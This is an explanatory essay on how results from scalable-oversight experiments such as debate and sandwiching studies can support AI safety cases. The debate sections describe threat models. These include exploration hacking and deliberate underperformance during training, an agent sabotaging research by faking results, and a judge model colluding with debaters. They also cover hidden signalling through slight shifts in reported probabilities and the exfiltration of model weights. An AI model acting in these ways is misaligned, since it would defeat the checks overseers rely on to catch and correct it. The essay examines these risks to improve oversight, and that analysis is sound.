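# Laboratory scalable oversight results as evidence in AI safety cases and regulatory filings

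## What a safety case claims and what an oversight experiment measures

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Laboratory experiments that test oversight methods usually produce a score, such as how often a person or a weaker model reaches the right verdict on a stronger model's answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Operators in nuclear power, offshore oil and defence write safety cases for regulators and other decision-makers, and AI developers have started to write them too. A developer who has to show that people can keep an advanced system under control will want to cite oversight scores. How well a score supports the claim of safety depends on the reasoning that connects them.

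### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases developed mostly in Britain. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, safety law there before 1974 consisted largely of specific mandatory measures, added piecemeal after accidents in each industry. An Act of 1965 had already set up a licensing regime for nuclear power that required safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then set general goals and left operators to show how they met them. After fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, a public inquiry led to safety case regulations for offshore installations. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) says the Windscale nuclear accident and the Clapham rail disaster also helped force the change. Military aviation uses a single safety case for each aircraft system. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer,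 the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for their own part, which works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting.

Many organisations take their definition of a safety case from a UK defence standard. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a Ministry of Defence procedure, reproduces it: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Nobody can argue that a system is safe in general, because the hazards depend on who uses it and for what.

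*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a widely used method for building safety cases, defines their parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment. The argument is the reason someone who accepts the evidence should accept the claim. Writers usually start from one broad claim and break it into narrower ones until a test or an analysis can settle each. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) includes the claim that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a stated number of years. Narrower claims then have to define "safe" and "current condition". The guide also tells inspectors that "evidence has no value unless it is appropriately linked to a claim", which is a stricter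 standard than most research papers have to meet.

The top claim of an AI safety case is often a limit on risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this claim has to concern outcomes. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process, and it could be true of a system that is not safe enough. The paper's illustrative target is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period of deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent with a more modest top claim, that a full case could be made once the developer has built the controls and gathered the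 evidence. This trial case supports only a decision to fund further work.

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety argument might fail. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) gives incomplete evidence and gaps in reasoning as the typical kinds. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which contradict a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which break the link between a claim and its support without contradicting the claim. Their example of undercutting closely resembles an oversight researcher's situation. Engineers run random tests on a piece of software and use a test oracle to decide whether each output is correct. They argue that the oracle is sound because they validated it extensively on the previous version of the software. But the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old validation doesn't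 cover the changed ones.

The weight of such evidence has a simple formula. Write c for the claim and e for the evidence. One popular measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The oracle would have had its good record on the old version whether or not it handles the new requirements. The two probabilities are equal, the measure is zero, and the evidence is worthless for this claim, however much work went into it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally want people to put numbers into the formula; rough judgements of low, medium and high are enough to expose the problem. The same question applies to an oversight score. If researchers would have seen the same gain on their question set whether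 or not the method works on the deployed system, the gain carries no weight for a claim about that system. In practice the probabilities will rarely be exactly equal, so the weight is more likely to be small than nil, but somebody has to argue for its size.

Even a complete-looking safety case can be badly wrong. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the findings of his inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case in 2004–05 had declared the aircraft safe, but they had left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal risk that fuel could reach very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety".

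AI developers have adopted the format quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) lists defeaters for it. Feakins and colleagues think the AI version has drifted from the original. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that lower the chance of harm, and testing is one part of that process, whereas AI safety cases tend to come at the end and to rely on the developer's failure to find problems. This criticism applies to some extent to oversight scores,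 which are test results. It applies less when a developer trains the system with the oversight method, because the method is then a design decision, but the safety case must still show that it worked in that training run.

### Why the experiments need known answers

Developers train much of an AI system's behaviour by having people compare or rate outputs and then favouring the ones they prefer. This works as long as the people can tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable labels, rewards or critiques in a way that stays effective after the models reach roughly human-level performance. Most proposals use AI systems to help, for instance by having one model criticise another or by splitting a hard question into easier pieces. A person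 or model, called the judge, must still give the verdict that decides the outcome or supplies the training reward.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though people may still judge them well, as they do when recognising a bus in a photograph. The difficulty comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of the paper's examples is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about a different, more capable model. Anyone who cites a laboratory oversight result in a safety case has to make the same kind of judgement.

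To check whether a judge reached the right verdict, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer that is known independently. The tasks that oversight methods are meant for may have no ground truth. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a matter of definition, since a task would not require scalable oversight if people could readily evaluate performance on it. Researchers therefore substitute questions with known answers and arrange for the judge to be unable to find those answers alone, for example because the judge lacks an expert's training or has only five minutes to read a long story. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends.

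The argument for using non-experts as stand-ins is that they face the same problem experts may one day face with stronger systems. They have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no straightforward way to be certain of anything. In the design that Bowman and colleagues favour, experts only mark the results at the end, and the hope is that people will eventually trust a method enough to use it without them. The weakness is in how tasks are selected. Researchers choose questions that somebody can already answer, which favours those that have a definite answer and that some human can check. This tends to exclude tasks on which experts disagree, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

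This work produces three kinds of number. A sandwiching score compares the accuracy that non-experts reach when they supervise a model with help to the performance of experts on the same task. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between a baseline score and a ceiling score that a method closes. Researchers use it mainly when they train a stronger model on a weaker one's labels. A debate accuracy gain is how many percentage points more accurate a judge is after AI systems have argued opposing sides than in some comparison condition.

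### From the score to the claim

Here are two sentences of the sort that a safety case would have to connect. Both are invented.

> Debate raised the judge's accuracy by ten points on this question set.

> This system will cause at most one serious undetected error in 10,000 tasks.

The upper sentence reports an observation, which is evidence. The lower sentence makes a claim about a particular system and its future use. The two share almost no terms, and an argument from the upper to the lower has to show that the experiment measured the right quantity, that the result transfers to the deployed system, that it holds up under optimisation, and that it has enough statistical support.

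A ten-point gain in a judge's accuracy could be a rise from 50% to 60% or from 85% to 95%, and its size depends on the condition used for comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of oversight by human judges, notes that earlier work found debate ahead of lone AI advisers in settings where those advisers argued for the right answer only half the time. The safety case's claim concerns errors that get past the judge, and even the judge's accuracy level doesn't determine how many do. Suppose the deployed system makes a serious error in one task in 100, the judge reviews every task, and the claim allows at most one serious error to get through in 10,000 tasks. The judge can then miss no more than one in 100 of the serious errors. In an experiment where half the answers were right and half wrong, a strict judge who rejected every wrong answer and 40% of the right ones would score 80%. So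 would a lenient judge who accepted every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones. If those rates held in deployment, the strict judge would let no serious errors through, and the lenient judge would let through 40 in 10,000 tasks, forty times the limit. Accuracy also doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones.

Applying an experiment's result to a deployed system raises the oracle problem again. The experiment used particular models, judges and questions, and the deployed system will differ in most of these respects. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, contractors who rely on data from earlier use are asked to demonstrate that the data apply to the updated system. With AI, the conditions of use change as well as the system. For example, Clymer and colleagues point out that evaluators will put less effort into finding jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules,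 than users collectively do after release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats doubts about such outside conditions separately from doubts about the evidence and the reasoning.

A judge's error rate can also change when a developer trains a system on the judge's verdicts, because the training rewards whatever the judge approves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge who misses 1% of errors in an ordinary sample may miss every error of one type, and training can make that type common. The laboratory figure would then greatly understate how often the judge misses the trained system's errors, even if it was accurate for the original sample.

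A very low error rate is hard to establish by testing. If serious errors go undetected in one of every 10,000 tasks, a 100-task test would on average find such an error once in every hundred repetitions, so one clean result is weak evidence of a rate that low. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs too rare to show up in an evaluation but common enough to occur in deployment. More studies provide less evidence than they seem to if they share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a system trustworthy but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten findings could be wrong, and a safety case that counted them as independent would claim far more confidence than they justify.

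## Where an oversight result fits in a safety argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) details how an oversight method could support a claim of safety. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper is a sketch because it concerns a future system and marks the evidence still missing. In debate, the method it uses, two AI debaters argue before a judge. The developer rewards whichever debater the judge favours, hoping that honest argument will be the best way to win.

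Earlier sketches of AI safety cases relied mostly on test results, while the central evidence in the debate-based sketch is theory about training. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes this approach as a middle ground between testing, which can't cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a model always behaves safely, which seems too hard. Researchers might prove that honesty wins the debate game when both sides play it well, then use experiments to show that training produced models that play it well.

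### An AI researcher in an offline data centre

The system is an agent that an AI company uses in-house and that is slightly better than people at AI research. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Developers send it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer. It works on them for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, which cannot run code, advises the developers and needs its own similar safety case.

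Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie does. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small, stated fraction of cases.
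3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher limit.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

None of these claims is about how accurate a judge was in an experiment. The debate experiments so far serve mainly as evidence for one of the second claim's many subclaims, three levels below it.

### Whether training reached an equilibrium

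The safety argument would rely partly on a proof that a suitable pair of debaters exists and that neither needs an unrealistic amount of computing power. It would also use evidence from the training run, where the developer would check that further training no longer raised the debaters' rewards much and that their answers looked reasonable.

Training that has converged may still have converged on the wrong behaviour. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, in order to keep it hidden from people. They think this is the most likely way for training to go wrong, but they call that judgement "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank.

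To rule out exploration hacking, a developer would need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. A flat reward curve does not provide this evidence, because the curve would flatten in much the same way whether the debaters had run out of better strategies or were avoiding them. Under the measure of evidential weight that Bloomfield and Rushby use, a flat curve therefore has almost no weight in favor of either explanation over the other.

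Nobody knows how to supply a robust guarantee. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing as well as it could, unless the opponent was holding back too. Their other ideas include looking inside the model, and they strongly expect that a new technique of this kind will be necessary. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that models can hold back during training. They trained models to underperform on certain tasks, and some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore the ability. Monitoring could detect them, which is encouraging for simple cases but well short of a guarantee.

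### Obfuscated arguments

Buhl and colleagues support the claim about errors at equilibrium, without known answers to check against, by comparing debate with a hypothetical procedure that would take far too many resources to run. This procedure would lay out every possible argument and counterargument as a branching tree and have a judge evaluate every branch. A real debate follows a single path through the tree. They compare this to a game of Go, which covers only one possible sequence of moves but still gives some evidence of who is the better player. The developer must then show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and that the full procedure's answers are mostly true.

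Obfuscated arguments are the main reason debate might not match the full procedure. An argument is obfuscated when it contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it is there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

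In earlier forms of debate, the opponent had to pick out the faulty step. Suppose one step in ten is faulty and nobody can tell which. A random choice finds it one time in ten. If the opponent has to make such a choice in each of three rounds, it reaches the flaw in one debate in 1,000, and the dishonest side wins the rest. The full procedure would have exposed the flaw, so in this case debate and the full procedure give different answers.

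Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove this advantage. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to state how probable each one is. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and in the last round a judge decides the small question that remains. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, including inconsistencies between consecutive rounds, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

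In the example with ten steps, the estimator can give each step a 10% chance of being flawed. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it cannot reliably identify a wrong estimate and gains almost nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth, on average over the questions, without much more effort than the prover uses.

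### The price of stability

An honest prover can also lose under these rules if the estimator can defeat a true conclusion by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. The proof therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong.

If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the claim that most did, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 100. If each subclaim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 2% for the drug and could be as high as 50% for the proof.

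If the prover has only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This makes the method less useful but not less safe. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that the arguments in AI research are stable enough, and they left that evidence box blank too.

A version of the prover-estimator paper dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. A safety case that cited the earlier proof would have contained a defeater that its readers could easily have missed, so proofs need independent checking as much as experiments do.

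*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that handles the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. The critic can either show that an argument is too delicate, which makes the prover lose, or check a subclaim picked at random, with some subclaims more likely to be picked than others. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers the prover relies on then don't support the claim, so one random check has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. An argument that relies on 50 papers out of 99 would be too delicate, because a single bad paper could change the result and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

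The chance of catching a false claim over d rounds is at least 1 in ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 repeated debates would catch the lie 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims in each round, the full procedure would require nearly a million judgements. The guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

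Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgements if it can only ask people questions and receive answers. This makes it look unlikely that a better protocol could do without stability, as Buhl and colleagues had hoped, unless researchers find some other way to use human judgement. Long arguments in which every step must hold will still take many human judgements to check.

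Researchers dispute whether any of this solves the original problem. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post about the protocol. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think that it solved the original examples or should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing a dishonest obfuscated argument from an honest one that looks like it. A protocol can be safe by rejecting both, but people then lose the honest answer. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and added that most later oversight experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. If so, the small number of reports from those experiments is poor evidence that obfuscation is rare.

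Whether models can be trained to play the game is a separate question. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models in *When Debate Fails*. The training did not converge, though they do not think this refutes the theory.

### Where trial debates come in

The proofs all assume that the human answer to the last small question is correct by definition. This matters a great deal for laboratory evidence, because the proofs can show that debate extends human judgement to harder problems, but studies of judges are needed to establish whether that judgement is any good.

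Buhl and colleagues make this a separate part of the argument that the full procedure's answers are mostly true. They divide it into two subclaims because people are too slow to judge every debate, so the developer would train a model to imitate them. The first is that human judgement has bounded systematic error, meaning that people do not go wrong in the same direction too often or too badly. The second is that the model's judgements stay close to those of the people it imitates. They suggest trial debates, in which people act as judges and researchers check their verdicts, as evidence for the first subclaim.

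Only systematic error matters here, because random mistakes should average out over a long training run. Consider two judges who are both right 90% of the time. The first makes mistakes at random, so on any given question the correct answer wins nine times out of ten, and training still favours it. The second is always wrong about one kind of question, which makes up a tenth of the total, so training rewards the wrong answer to those questions every time. If an experiment measured only overall accuracy, both judges would get the same score. To be useful for this subclaim, its results would also have to show whether different judges made the same mistakes, and on which questions.

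The sketch attaches three defeaters to the trial debates. The most basic is that nobody has said what level of systematic error is low enough. Without a threshold, a developer can report that debate improved human judgement, but not that the judgement is good enough. Barnes similarly said in the forum discussion that researchers running experiments should ask whether a method gets the correct answer with very high reliability, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

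The results may also fail to generalise from verifiable domains such as mathematics to the questions that make up much of the agent's work, such as which experiment to run next. Some experimenters acknowledge this limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) addresses what it calls "a narrower prerequisite", namely whether debate gives a weaker judge a better signal in domains where the answer can be checked.

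Finally, judges may have biases that nobody has identified. When the correct answers are unknown, researchers can check whether verdicts look sensible and test judges for familiar biases, but this will not reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always found cheerful-sounding claims more probable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit this bias. Irving replied that such a bias could undermine even the full procedure, before debate is introduced. He thought the problem especially relevant to automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

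The choice of judge in an experiment affects which subclaim the result supports. If the judge is a language model, the score is weak evidence about human error, and good performance by human judges may not carry over to a model that imitates people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and model judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries and found the difference stated in its title. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that a model imitating human judges might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether the model can deceive in this way, but doubt that the test will work for very capable judges.

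Even excellent judges would not be enough if the subject were poorly suited to debate. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, comes from long experience and is hard to defend step by step. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against it. Buhl and colleagues look to theoretical arguments to answer these objections, so better scores from trial debates would not remove them.

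### How many errors the use can tolerate

The developer continues the debate training during deployment to stop the error rate from drifting. Every answer and action goes to debate, and the developer retrains the agent at short intervals. The developer needs mostly practical evidence that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

This arrangement tolerates some errors before each update, so it depends on low stakes. Paul Christiano set out the idea in a 2021 essay, *low stakes alignment*. The agent may do badly for a while when it meets new kinds of decision, but retraining on those decisions will correct it, and if each decision matters little, the delay does little harm. If L is the largest loss that one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the developer retrains, stakes are low when L × k is small compared with everything at stake.

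Suppose an agent will make a million decisions (T), each of which can waste at most £1,000 of computing time (L), so the worst possible total is £1 billion. If the developer retrains after every 20 decisions (k), the agent can waste at most L × k, or £20,000, before the next update. With a perfect training signal, the total loss grows no faster than L × k × √T. Leaving aside a constant factor, that is £20 million here, or 2% of the worst case. Debate is not a perfect signal, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term for the remaining errors, L × T multiplied by the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, this term is £1 million. As the number of decisions grows, the first term shrinks per decision while the second stays constant per decision.

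Without a good way to tell which errors the judges miss, the safety argument assumes that each remaining error does as much harm as it could. The risk that an agent sabotages a research paper then depends on how many bad actions sabotage takes and whether the agent could fit that many into one run. An agent that takes 5,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1% makes five bad ones on average. If sabotage takes 50, this average doesn't rule it out, because 99 clean runs followed by one with 500 bad actions would give the same average. The developer must therefore also retrain often enough to interrupt a bad run. A separate check of each finished paper through repeated debate is meant to make sabotage harder still.

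Defeaters apply here as well. Continued training may make the agent capable enough to do the same damage with fewer bad actions. The agent may mislead people over a long period without writing anything strictly false. The company may not follow its own procedure, and copies of the same model may coordinate across runs despite the resets.

In high-stakes use, the argument fails even if debate works as intended. Suppose one of the million decisions could release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at a cost of £1 billion. L × k is then at least £1 billion even if the developer retrains after every decision, because the retraining comes after the damage. Occasional errors are no longer tolerable, and continued training no longer protects against a model that behaves well until a decision matters. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems will probably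 not be low-stakes. Among other things, they hope to run debates on proposed actions before the agent carries them out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

They themselves judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. They suggest that several independent arguments, each with flaws, might together make a decent safety case. In the corrected paper of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still say that the full sketch has many more gaps to fill.

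Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a problem that would remain even if every verdict were correct. A debater usually has several acceptable ways to win, and it can choose among them for reasons of its own. They show mathematically that a debater can shade its reported probabilities too slightly to affect the result, and so pass on information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An experiment that scores only the final verdict would count such a debate as a success. Checking for consistent shading across rounds reduces the opportunity to do this but makes more work for the judge.

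## What sandwiching experiments show

Sandwiching experiments are a more general way than trial debates to find out how well people judge a model's work. They are named for the model's place between the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who score the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues published the first test of it in 2022.

### How the design works

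Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model is trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken material, so it could give good advice but doesn't do so reliably. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or a medical book. They might ask it the same question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay the same.

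Researchers start by choosing a task that the model could do well but doesn't, so that supervisors have some hidden ability to bring out. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on good examples, would make it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task.

The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. They work with the model until they are satisfied with its performance, using whatever aid the researchers want to test but nothing from the experts, not even written material. The experts examine the model's behaviour only after the non-experts have finished, and compare it with how the model behaves under their own careful supervision.

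Researchers can then improve the aid and repeat the process. At the end they should be able to say whether this type of aid is good enough and, if it isn't, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current systems. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, used questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

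| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than the model alone or people alone. On the exam questions, the average participant closed about 10 points of the 24-point gap between the best model score and the estimated expert score, which is a guess about how a committee of specialists would do. The "experts" on the reading task were people who had no time limit.

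The scores exclude one person from each group. These two beat the model without help (scoring 84% and 89%), so they didn't meet the design's requirement that participants be non-experts. Excluding them was reasonable, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

The participants' confidence is a bigger problem for a safety case. On the exam task, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. That is about 16 of the group's 22 errors. On the reading task, about 11 of the 14 errors were made at the highest confidence. If a company had sent only the doubtful answers for a second check, it would have missed most of the errors. Bowman and colleagues say their results are not strong enough to justify using this method where the stakes are high.

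### Checking the model or deferring to it

A person working with a model can beat the model alone in two ways. The person might find the model's mistakes by questioning it, which is what oversight requires. Or they might answer the questions they already know the answers to and copy the model's answers to the rest.

Copying the model's answers could account for much of the participants' improvement. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 57. They will get about 57 right in total, which matches the participants' unaided score on the exam questions. The model got 57% of exam questions right when simply asked. At that rate, someone who copied its answers to the 57 questions they didn't know would score between 75 and 76 without checking anything. The real participants averaged 75.4 with the model's help. The match may be partly luck, since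 a model will probably do worse than its average on questions that people also find hard.

*Confirmation bias* includes a new analysis of the 2022 conversations that supports the same conclusion. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment. This is fairly weak evidence, because hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reading task showed no such pattern. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the story, which let them check what it told them.

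If people do well mainly because they have knowledge that the model lacks, their advantage will shrink as models learn more. The researchers therefore ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know anything about: law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They picked two-choice questions so that the model's answer was right three times out of four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

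In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own accuracy was 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 times. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of those cases, but they ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right. The figure of 72 slightly overstates how well participants oversaw the model, since in 20 of those cases the model simply supported the right answer when the participant talked to it. In 40 of the 72, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Counting only those 40, people used something like real oversight to correct about one in five of the model's errors.

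Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Those cases matter most for safety, so the finding is encouraging, though it comes from an unplanned comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check facts. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Freelancers with the list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who used the web but never saw the model's answer also averaged 73%. Two of those ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and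 two did very badly.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not get rid of it. Anyone who reviews the work of a system with a good reputation will start from a similar belief.

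These results are stronger evidence against two simple kinds of help than against AI assistance in general, because the help was not very good. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. They scored every verdict against labels from high-quality human raters, which makes the study close to a sandwiching experiment, though without subject experts. Ordinary raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

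The AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore gave those sentences to people and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found. Showing raters the AI's explanations, confidence and verdicts was less helpful, because it led them to rely on the AI too much.

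People and AI together clearly did better here than the AI alone. But nobody reviewed the other 1,638 sentences, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI got about 125 of them wrong. These make up about three quarters of the errors left in the best result. The method works when an AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. If a model gave wrong answers with high confidence, whether by mistake or deliberately, those answers would escape human review.

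As raters gained practice, seeing the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and some of the more leading kinds of help made it worse. A company that tests an aid on new recruits could therefore misjudge how well it will work for staff who use it every day.

### When simulated people do the supervising

Zhou, Xi and colleagues used newer models and a more open-ended task in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026). A user without software expertise wants a website and has to get a model to write a professional document setting out what the site must do. Their system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them, though the user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The score is the share of the user's actual requirements that appear in the finished document.

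Across 37 test cases, the system raised GPT-5's score from 0.503, for an ordinary conversation with the user, to 0.670. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.565 to 0.618, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.359 to 0.554. The Gemini gain is the paper's headline "54%" improvement, but its size depends a good deal on the baseline, since Google's coding tool scored 0.464 with no conversation at all. Anthropic's coding tool, also without conversation, scored 0.597, only 0.021 below the new system with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

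Almost none of this involved people. The user was another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which was given the hidden requirements and told to act like a non-expert. Language models also wrote the requirements and scored the documents. Zhou and colleagues checked these substitutes. Three different models mostly agreed on the scores, and human annotators objected to only 0.5% of the scoring criteria, but the simulated user matched human annotators' answers only 68% of the time. When one real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, the scores again rose as the conversation went on.

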